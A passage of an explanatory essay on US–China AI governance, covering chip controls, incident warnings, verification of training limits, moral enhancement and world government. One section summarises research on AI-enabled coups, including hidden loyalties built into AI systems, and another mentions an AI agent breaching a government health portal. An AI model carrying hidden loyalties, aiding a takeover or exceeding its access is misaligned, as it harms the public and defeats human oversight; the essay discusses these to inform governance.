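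The next day China's Commerce Ministry said the rule ran counter to the presidents' understandings. It threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. None of the published agreements on AI forbids export controls. But a Chinese official judging how far to trust American promises would have learned more from the rule than from Trump's remark, because the rule will cost American companies sales, while Trump gave up nothing by making the remark.

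Bessent says competition does not affect the understanding about military decisions. This is plausible, since the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on some dangers while competing over almost everything else. The same claim would be much less plausible for a limit on development, which would restrict the competition itself.

The controls could make AI safer by widening the American lead, or more dangerous by increasing hostility. In Armstrong's model, a team with a bigger lead can afford to be more careful. Bessent makes a related argument about security, that the American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks. But enmity is fixed in Armstrong's model, and restrictions that China's foreign ministry calls economic coercion probably increase it. In the model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a very hostile state that has fallen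 behind may risk using an unsafe system.

Many Chinese commentators argue that further curbs will only push Chinese companies to become self-sufficient, according to Asia Times. Bessent partly agrees. He says Chinese companies have ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chips they are allowed to buy, because they are trying to develop their own. But he thinks they are probably many years behind, in which case the controls could preserve the American lead for some time.

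### What a lead is worth

Even if Trump and Xi trusted each other completely, they might not agree to limit AI development, because a limit would probably leave the United States ahead. The American broadcaster VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

Suppose a Chinese leader values catching up at 10, losing an unrestricted race at 2, and staying behind under a safer, shared limit at 5. If he thinks he has a 50 per cent chance of catching up, the race is worth 6 to him, so he will refuse the limit even if he is certain that the Americans would keep it. He will prefer the limit only if he puts his chance of catching up below 37.5 per cent.

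On these numbers, the Chinese engineers whom Remler describes as impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair" have good reason to want a limit, but the same gap gives Americans less reason to offer one. Aalok Mehta, also of CSIS, said in May that there was almost no support among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI, because they believed the winner of the race would take everything.

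Two leaders can also be friends without caring about each other's people. Trump can like Xi and still want the United States to win. A leader who gave Chinese and American lives equal weight would care much less about who was ahead, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that either president thinks this way.

### Mistakes and silence

Friendlier leaders could do more to prevent a misunderstanding after an accident. After the attack on Hugging Face, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If an American AI agent shut down a Chinese hospital, Chinese officials would have to work out quickly whether the United States had attacked them.

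Once the United States and China have a channel for warning each other about incidents, failing to use it can make an accident look like an attack. Suppose accidents and attacks are equally likely, and a government warns the other side after 80 per cent of accidents but also sends a false warning to cover up 20 per cent of attacks. A warning then raises the probability that the incident was an accident from 50 to 80 per cent, while silence lowers it to 20 per cent.

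A government may also stay silent because it doesn't know what has happened. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to make their big AI companies report serious incidents at home. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one government warns the other, and would probably need technical staff. He added that how long the channel lasted would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

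Two presidents who trusted each other could order most of this without giving up any of their countries' technology. Many American specialists therefore see it as the most promising part of the talks. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the most realistic first goal is for each country to explain how it sees the risks.

Chinese officials have said in public that they want to cooperate. Xi gave a speech on the global governance of AI in Shanghai in July. In January 2025 Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that a driver on an expressway would not dare to accelerate without being sure that the brakes worked. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) lists both speeches. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American group that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, so it has a reason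 to look for encouraging signs.)

Tian (2026) reports in *World does not want ‘AI Iron Curtain’, China’s Communist Party mouthpiece says* that the party's newspaper, *People's Daily*, has called AI a "new frontier" for cooperation with the United States. A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai writes that preventing AI risks may become a shared issue that transcends the two countries' geopolitical interests. Such statements are easy to make and do not show that China would accept a limit on its own development, but they do count against the claim that Chinese leaders will not talk about safety at all.

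### Checking what a data centre is doing

Even if the two presidents trusted each other, they would still need verification, because an agreement to limit AI training would depend on what thousands of engineers did. A president might not know about a secret project in his own country, just as Gorbachev may not have known about parts of the Soviet germ weapons programme.

Most proposals for verification focus on chips, because training the most powerful models takes many thousands of specialised chips that few companies can make. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit suggests that chips could occasionally save a record of the model they are training. Inspectors would examine the records from a sample of chips, and the developer would have to show that these records came from a permitted training run. Governments would also track chips from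 the factory onwards so that inspectors would know where to find them.

Inspectors can detect a forbidden training run by examining a small sample of a country's chips. Suppose a country has a million chips and uses 1 per cent of them for such a run. Inspectors who examine 300 chips at random have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one that was used in it. But if the country keeps those 10,000 chips in a data centre that the inspectors don't know about, the inspectors could examine every chip on their list and find nothing.

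*Verification methods for international AI agreements*, a 2024 paper by Akash Wasil and colleagues, considers ways of finding secret data centres and secret training. Satellite pictures and estimates of electricity use require little or no help from the suspected country. Inspections of data centres and chip factories require its permission, and some other methods require new features in the chips.

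*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent layers of checks, so that a cheat who got past one might still be caught by another. The layers include security features in chips, separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and programmes for whistleblowers. The report concludes that countries could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI, but that engineers still had to build or thoroughly test some of the technology. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* were still asking for such tools in July 2026.

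The dispute over chips makes verification harder. The American government is tightening its controls because it thinks buyers are passing chips on illegally, and a smuggled chip would be missing from the inspectors' list. As Chinese companies make more of their own chips, Nvidia's sales records will also account for a smaller share of the chips in China. To solve this, both governments would have to open their factories to inspection, but each is trying to keep its methods secret from the other.

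Better training methods would also weaken a limit based on computing power. If developers learn each year to get the same result with half the computing, the limit has to fall by half each year to have the same effect. The two governments would have to keep agreeing on lower limits, or the existing ones would become less effective.

The understanding about military decisions would be even harder to check. A large data centre is difficult to hide because it needs a lot of electricity and cooling. But a foreign observer who sees a missile launch cannot tell whether an officer or a computer program made the decision.

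### Rivals at home and future presidents

Trump's officials have disagreed about China. Bessent had publicly described differences with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, over chip restrictions, but after Shenzhen he said everyone in the administration was committed to following Trump's instructions. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thinks divisions within the administration are driving the latest curbs. She says this gives China a reason to stay close to Trump, whom she calls Xi's "best option".

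Trump does have influence over these disputes. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, was the industry's most prominent opponent of chip controls on China until he resigned on 12 November. The company reappointed him 11 days later, and Trump confirmed that he and other officials had worked behind the scenes to bring him back, according to *Trump nevie, či bude Putin na nadchádzajúcom summite G20 v Miami* (2026), a report on the next summit by the Slovak news agency TASR.

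But Trump has less influence over Congress, which the Democrats won in the midterm elections. William Yang of the International Crisis Group says the Democrats are signalling strongly that they will push for strict controls on advanced chips when the new Congress meets in January. So Xi could persuade Trump to relax the controls and still face new ones from Congress.

Chinese experts differ in how much hope they place in the presidents. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University says that the elections have not changed Trump's basic approach to China, and that officials on both sides should now put the presidents' understandings into practice. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University is more pessimistic and expects no substantive change from summits because the United States has chosen strategic competition. *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), a paper on the May summit from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative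 American institute, similarly says that future talks will manage tensions without resolving the core conflicts.

Trump also has only about two years left in office. Even if he is right that there will be no problem while he and Xi are in charge, a ten-year limit on AI would have to survive at least two more American presidential elections. The Geneva talks lapsed when Biden's presidency ended, although Xi was still in power. An incident channel with permanent staff and agreed procedures would be more likely to last, because officials could use it even if their presidents disliked each other.

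Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December. They also have tariff cuts to settle and a trade truce that expires on 10 January, so AI may not be their first concern.

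## Proposals to improve people's motives or give one authority control

A treaty between the United States and China would leave each government with the same motives and the same rival. More radical proposals would change the motives or end the rivalry. The philosophers Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson want research into drugs and other treatments that would make people more moral. Other writers have considered what would happen if a single authority governed the world.

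Both proposals go much further than replacing a president, and both may have the same weakness. A plan to put good people in charge is circular if it works only when good people carry it out.

### Morality for small groups

In *Unfit for the future* (2012), an article drawn from their book of the same name, Savulescu and Persson argue that human morality evolved in groups of no more than about 150 people, whose tools affected only the land around them. Members of these groups cared mainly about family and friends and distrusted strangers. They felt worse about causing harm than about failing to help, and less responsible for harm they caused along with many others.

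These habits work badly when billions of people share one atmosphere. Suppose a flight does $200 of damage to the climate, spread evenly over eight billion people. Each of them loses two or three millionths of a cent, mostly long after the flight. A herdsman who overgrazes the village pasture has to face his neighbours, but the passenger will never meet anyone who can trace a loss to him.

Voting may not help. According to the "jury theorem", the majority of a large group can be right much more often than its individual members. If 10,001 people vote independently and each has a 51 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. But Savulescu and Persson point out that the theorem also works in reverse. If a bias towards the near future cuts each voter's chance of being right to 49 per cent, the majority will be wrong about 98 per cent of the time.

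*Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011) also argues that it is easier to harm people than to help them. Most drivers could kill several people on any day by ploughing into a crowd, but few ever get the chance to save as many. The World Health Organization took ten years to eradicate smallpox, while people who released a modified virus at every major airport could start an epidemic far more quickly. The paper argues that as such weapons spread, somebody will want to use them unless humanity becomes much more moral.

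The two philosophers' case for moral improvement is weak for weapons that anyone can use, because one attacker may be enough. A treatment that worked on 99 per cent of humanity would leave about 80 million people unchanged, which is why Bostrom expects little from preference modification against such weapons. The two philosophers claim only that moral improvement is necessary, not that it is sufficient. Their case is stronger for problems like climate change, where most people's ordinary behaviour does the damage.

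They want researchers to look for ways to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice with drugs, genetic changes or devices that affect the brain, alongside traditional moral education. They think these traits have a biological basis, partly because identical twins tend to have a similar sense of justice. They also think women are generally more altruistic than men, and suggest that biomedical methods could make men more like women in this respect. But a biological basis does not guarantee a treatment, since height also has a biological basis and no drug makes adults taller.

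### Objections to moral enhancement

The most obvious objection is that the treatments do not exist. *Egalitarianism and Moral Bioenhancement* points out that supporters extrapolate from a few studies of drugs such as oxytocin and propranolol. Savulescu and Persson admit that the research may not succeed in time, or at all, but argue that the danger is serious enough to justify it.

A drug that increases kindness could increase the wrong sort. Sparrow, in *Better living through chemistry*, says that MDMA (ecstasy) encourages compassion, but that people who take it will often act less morally when they need to follow abstract principles or consider distant strangers. If a drug made a president love her own people more, she might become keener to win a race on their behalf.

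In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), the philosopher John Harris doubts that anyone can target morality directly, and argues that the only reliable methods of improving it are upbringing, education and improvements to thinking in general. Persson and Savulescu reply that people often know what is right but fail to do it, and that better thinking may not fix this. They add that someone can understand that racism is false and still react badly to foreigners.

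Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan compare hostility towards outsiders to the armour that some water fleas grow only if they detect a predator while developing. On this view, people who grow up safe and prosperous can extend their concern to strangers without medical help. In *Moral hard-wiring and moral enhancement*, Persson and Savulescu accept that social measures matter a great deal and may matter more than medical ones. But they argue that safety does not remove other biases, such as favouring relatives or caring more about one identified victim than about a statistic. They also note that rich democracies officially hold that all people have equal worth, yet only a few give even 0.7 per cent of national income in aid.

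If Powell and Buchanan are right, a technology race is a particularly bad time to rely on goodwill, because each side is a threat to the other. Reducing the threat, for instance through inspections, might improve people's motives more than trying to change them directly.

#### Who would take the treatment

The people who most need moral enhancement are probably the least likely to volunteer. According to *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* (Gibson, 2020), Persson and Savulescu therefore suggested in 2008 that treatment would have to be compulsory to remove the danger of a catastrophe that would end worthwhile life on Earth. They now call their proposal "cautious" and present medical treatment as one method among several.

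A voluntary programme might still help, even if the most selfish citizens refused treatment. Savulescu and Persson think that democratic politicians avoid tough climate laws because supporting them would lose them the next election. If enough voters chose to become more concerned about future generations, a politician could support such laws and keep her job.

Compulsory moral enhancement would not solve the problem between countries. A government that treated all its citizens while its rival treated none would be in the same position as the leader in the earlier prisoner's dilemma who is careful while her selfish rival races. Each government might therefore wait for the other to go first, which would make moral enhancement itself a collective action problem.

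Even if every country took part, kinder people could still fail to cooperate, as Parfit's devoted parents and Regan's two button-pressers do. Savulescu and Persson's own example is a herdsman who should graze fewer cattle only if he trusts enough other herdsmen to do the same. He could become more generous and still not know what the others will do. A treatment programme might help, since it is easier to check whether people have taken a pill than whether they are kind, but a government that wanted to cheat could hand out sugar pills.

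#### Who decides what counts as better

Philosophers have not agreed on what moral enhancement should involve. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* (Specker, Focquaert and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 85 articles and found six groups of arguments, one of them about whether such agreement is possible. *Towards a systematic evaluation of moral bioenhancement* (Kudlek, 2022) still found no consensus.

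The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *moral enhancement wont work* (2014) objects that unenhanced people would have to design any policy on moral enhancement, so the policy would reflect their present moral defects. Savulescu and Persson call this the bootstrapping problem. They accept that the people who need improvement would have to develop and choose the treatments, and that this is risky, but they think humanity's situation is desperate enough to justify the risk.

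People with flawed motives can sometimes instil better ones in others. Parents and teachers with many prejudices, for example, have sometimes raised children with fewer. But that process is slow, and many different people carry it out, so no single mistake spoils it. A compulsory programme would let a government choose which virtues to instil, and a government in an arms race might well decide that its citizens most lacked loyalty. Such a programme therefore depends heavily on having the right people in charge from the start. A voluntary programme depends less on who is in charge, but its potential benefits are also smaller.

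Persson and Savulescu have also imagined a way to prevent atrocities without improving people's motives. Their "God Machine" is a computer that predicts people's decisions and blocks any decision to commit an atrocity. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), they argue that it would leave people a great deal of freedom, and that protecting victims would justify the freedom lost. Harris objects in *Moral Blindness* that being good requires choosing for a reason not to do wrong, not just happening to do no evil. He may be right, but potential victims would probably accept people just happening to do no evil. The more serious problem is that whoever defined an atrocity for the machine would in effect rule the world.

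### A world with one ruler

Bostrom defines a **singleton** as a world order in which a single agency makes decisions at the highest level and can prevent threats to its own authority. The agency could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI system, and the term doesn't imply that it is good or bad.

A singleton would end races between states because no state could start one. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, even a selfish authority would choose care for both sides if it controlled them and benefited from their total payoff. Similarly, in the experiments with elected leaders, all but the least generous leaders usually made everyone contribute. Alexander, who described the fish farms, hopes that a superintelligent AI with human values could do the same for the whole world.

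Nobody has ever ruled the whole world, and establishing such rule could be dangerous. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi of the Center for the Governance of AI, a research institute, considers two main routes. Countries might gradually hand over power to international organisations, although at present these can rarely do more than withhold aid or access to markets. Or one country might conquer the rest after its economy suddenly pulled ahead. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1 per cent to about 15 per cent. If a country with 15 per cent of world output grew by 30 per cent a year while the others grew by 3 per cent, its share would reach 95 per cent in about twenty years.

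If one group were close to gaining sole control, its rivals would expect this and might attack while they still could. The prospect of ruling the world also makes victory more valuable, which gives each side a stronger reason to race. A proposal to end all races by giving one authority control could therefore make the race for that control more dangerous.

#### Mistakes with nobody to correct them

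A single ruler avoids the unilateralist's curse, in which one mistaken government approves a dangerous experiment while the others hold back, but makes some other mistakes more likely to be fatal. Suppose that five independent governments each have a 10 per cent chance of choosing a bad farming policy, which ruins the harvest only in the country that adopts it. The chance that all five choose badly is 1 in 100,000, and otherwise those that fail can copy those that succeed. A single government with the same judgement has a 10 per cent chance of ruining everyone's harvest.

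The economist Bryan Caplan worries that a world government could become a permanent tyranny. In a passage that Assadi quotes from the essay "The Totalitarian Threat", Caplan says that its rulers would have no direct evidence that a better way of life was possible. They could also let the economy and science stagnate "without falling behind", because there would be no rival states. Stagnation might even help them stay in power, since forbidding all change is easier than working out which changes are threatening.

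Robin Hanson worries that even a kind world government could decay. He argues that legal systems, software and firms all seem to decay with age, as living things do, and that competition between the largest systems has so far been the only reliable remedy. A hopelessly bureaucratic firm loses its customers to a newer one, but a world government in the same condition would carry on because it would have no rival to replace it.

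Hanson is probably right about this, but competition removes failing systems only if something survives to replace them. It worked on airlines and empires because others remained, but it would not work on a civilisation that had released a germ capable of killing everyone. Hanson also thinks that competition has on the whole produced lives worth living, so he worries less than Alexander about it changing what future people value.

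Even an excellent ruler eventually has to be replaced. Suppose each ruler serves for twenty years and has a 95 per cent chance of being decent, but a bad one can make sure that only bad ones follow. The chance that the world still has a decent ruler is about 60 per cent after 200 years and about 36 per cent after 400. Assadi mentions that longer lives, or AI systems that never age, might let a ruler's values last indefinitely. This would avoid the risk of a bad successor, but everything would depend on the first choice of ruler.

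A singleton also ends rivalry only at the highest level. A world government could still have ministries that hid things from it. Its head would still have to please whoever could remove her. If those people came from one region or one party, she might have to put their interests ahead of everyone else's.

### Taking power with AI

Until now, even dictators have needed many people to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can leak information or resign. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this protection by doing the work of the people who might refuse.

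They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Someone at an AI company could build a hidden loyalty into systems that the army or the government later used. Or a few people could have sole access to the most capable systems for a time, and use them to plan and carry out a takeover before anyone else caught up.

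OpenAI's staff helped to bring Sam Altman back by threatening to leave. The threat would have counted for much less if AI systems had been doing most of their work. The staff's loss of leverage would have weakened the directors' opponents in that case, but in another it could equally protect a chief executive who was planning something terrible.

Davidson and his co-authors recommend that developers make their systems refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check those systems for hidden loyalties, and avoid giving a small group sole use of the most powerful capabilities. These measures do not require a good president or chief executive, but somebody has to put them in place while leaders still need other people's help, because a leader who no longer needs it can refuse the measures.

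#### "A strong and smart president"

On 14 September 2026, two days after Dario Amodei called for slower AI development, Donald Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (Scribner, 2026) reports that he added, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

Trump claimed that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, and was not saying that it should leave them alone. CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) says it is unclear which powers he meant. His vice-president, JD Vance, thought that companies begging for regulation felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse". That is a fair suspicion, and a president who is independent of the companies could be useful because he could make all the American laboratories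 slow down together, which none of them can do alone.

Former vice-president Kamala Harris called the same day for new laws, a federal oversight body and an international agreement that included China. EURweb's *Trump Says He's the AI Guardrail* contrasts Trump's reliance on his own judgement with safeguards that would outlast any one president. MeriTalk's *Trump Rejects Calls for More AI Regulation, Calls Safety Concerns a ‘Hoax’* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted Trump and Xi Jinping to negotiate a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

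Harris and Sanders are right that a president cannot do the job alone. An American president does not govern China, so his strength does not end the race between the two countries, and Trump's own remark about winning suggests that he means to run in it. Nor does being strong and smart make someone careful with other people's lives. Any extra powers he gained would pass in about two years to a successor whom his supporters might not trust at all. Of all the proposals, this one depends most openly on having the right person in charge. (Trump has not relied on it entirely. Two weeks later he signed the White House accord, which provides for outside auditors.)

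### Cooperation without a world government

Assadi mainly worries about what he calls an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. He gives farming as a historical example. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but the same land could feed more of them, so they tended to win fights over it. Over thousands of years, nearly everyone ended up farming without anyone having decided that they should.

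He thinks a world government could prevent such a future, and so could strong cooperation between independent countries. A third possibility is that defence becomes so much easier than attack that a group can ignore its competitors, as hunter-gatherers on remote islands could before ships reached them. If competition decides everything when all three are missing, an evolutionary future is at least as likely as all three failing. Someone who thinks each would have an even chance of working if the others failed must therefore accept a risk of at least one in eight. To put the risk below 1 per cent, she would have to be nearly 80 per cent confident in each.

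Of these possibilities, cooperation between independent countries requires the least of rulers. This kind of cooperation already works in some places. In the 1970s the fishermen of Alanya, in Turkey, divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along by one spot each day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones. The fishermen enforced the rules themselves. Assadi considers whether rival states could also cooperate this way, either because future technology helps them share information and make binding promises or because their values grow more alike.

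#### Sharing information

Assadi, drawing on the political scientist James Fearon, explains that countries often fight because they disagree about who would win. Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. If both think the stronger country has a 60 per cent chance of winning, the stronger country expects 50 from a war and the weaker one expects 30. Both would then prefer any division that gives the stronger country between 50 and 70 to fighting. But if the stronger country privately puts its chances at 85 per cent, it will demand at least 75, while the weaker one will offer no more than 70, so they can't agree on a division.

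Countries could settle this by showing each other their weapons, but this might reveal how to destroy them. Assadi suggests that new kinds of cryptography could one day let a country prove a single fact, such as that its missiles would survive an attack, without revealing where they are. Reliable lie detectors could let leaders prove what they intend. But he warns that technology might improve deception just as much.

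#### Binding promises

Even countries that agree about their chances may not trust each other to keep a bargain. If the stronger one accepts 60 per cent of the territory, it becomes stronger still and may later try to take the rest. One remedy is for each country to deposit a large sum, which it loses if it breaks the agreement. Like the penalty in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, this works even among selfish governments, as long as whoever holds the money is honest. But it cannot work if the prize for cheating is control of the world, because no country could deposit enough to outweigh that.

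Another suggestion is that rivals jointly build "treaty bots", robots that would enforce an agreement whatever either side later wanted. Each side would have to be sure that the other had not tampered with the design. A programming contest in 2015 showed how hard that could be. It asked for software that would appear to check honestly whether objects were nuclear weapons, but would secretly accept fakes. The winning program accepted an object with very little nuclear material by changing how much of the data it analysed. A country could have used it to get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

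Some writers expect advanced AI systems to avoid this problem by reading each other's code. Assadi doubts this because today's systems are huge networks of learned numbers, and future ones may understand their own workings no better than people understand their brains.

#### Growing more alike

Countries would need fewer promises if they wanted the same things. As people grow richer, they gain less from each extra dollar and have more to lose in a war, so they may fight less over wealth. Many of their political disagreements may also turn out to be about facts, which better research could settle. If moral questions have right answers, people may gradually discover them, as they have in physics.

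This would achieve much of what Savulescu and Persson want without anyone having to choose a treatment or force it on others. But it is the least reliable of Assadi's suggestions. Some people never seem to have enough money, and two countries that both want to be the world's leading power are in conflict because only one of them can be.

The methods that rely on information and deposits do better on this test than moral enhancement or a world government, because selfish leaders could use them to reach agreements that benefit both sides. But they could also be misused. If a lie detector were good enough to let two presidents trust each other, a dictator could use it to question every general about his loyalty.
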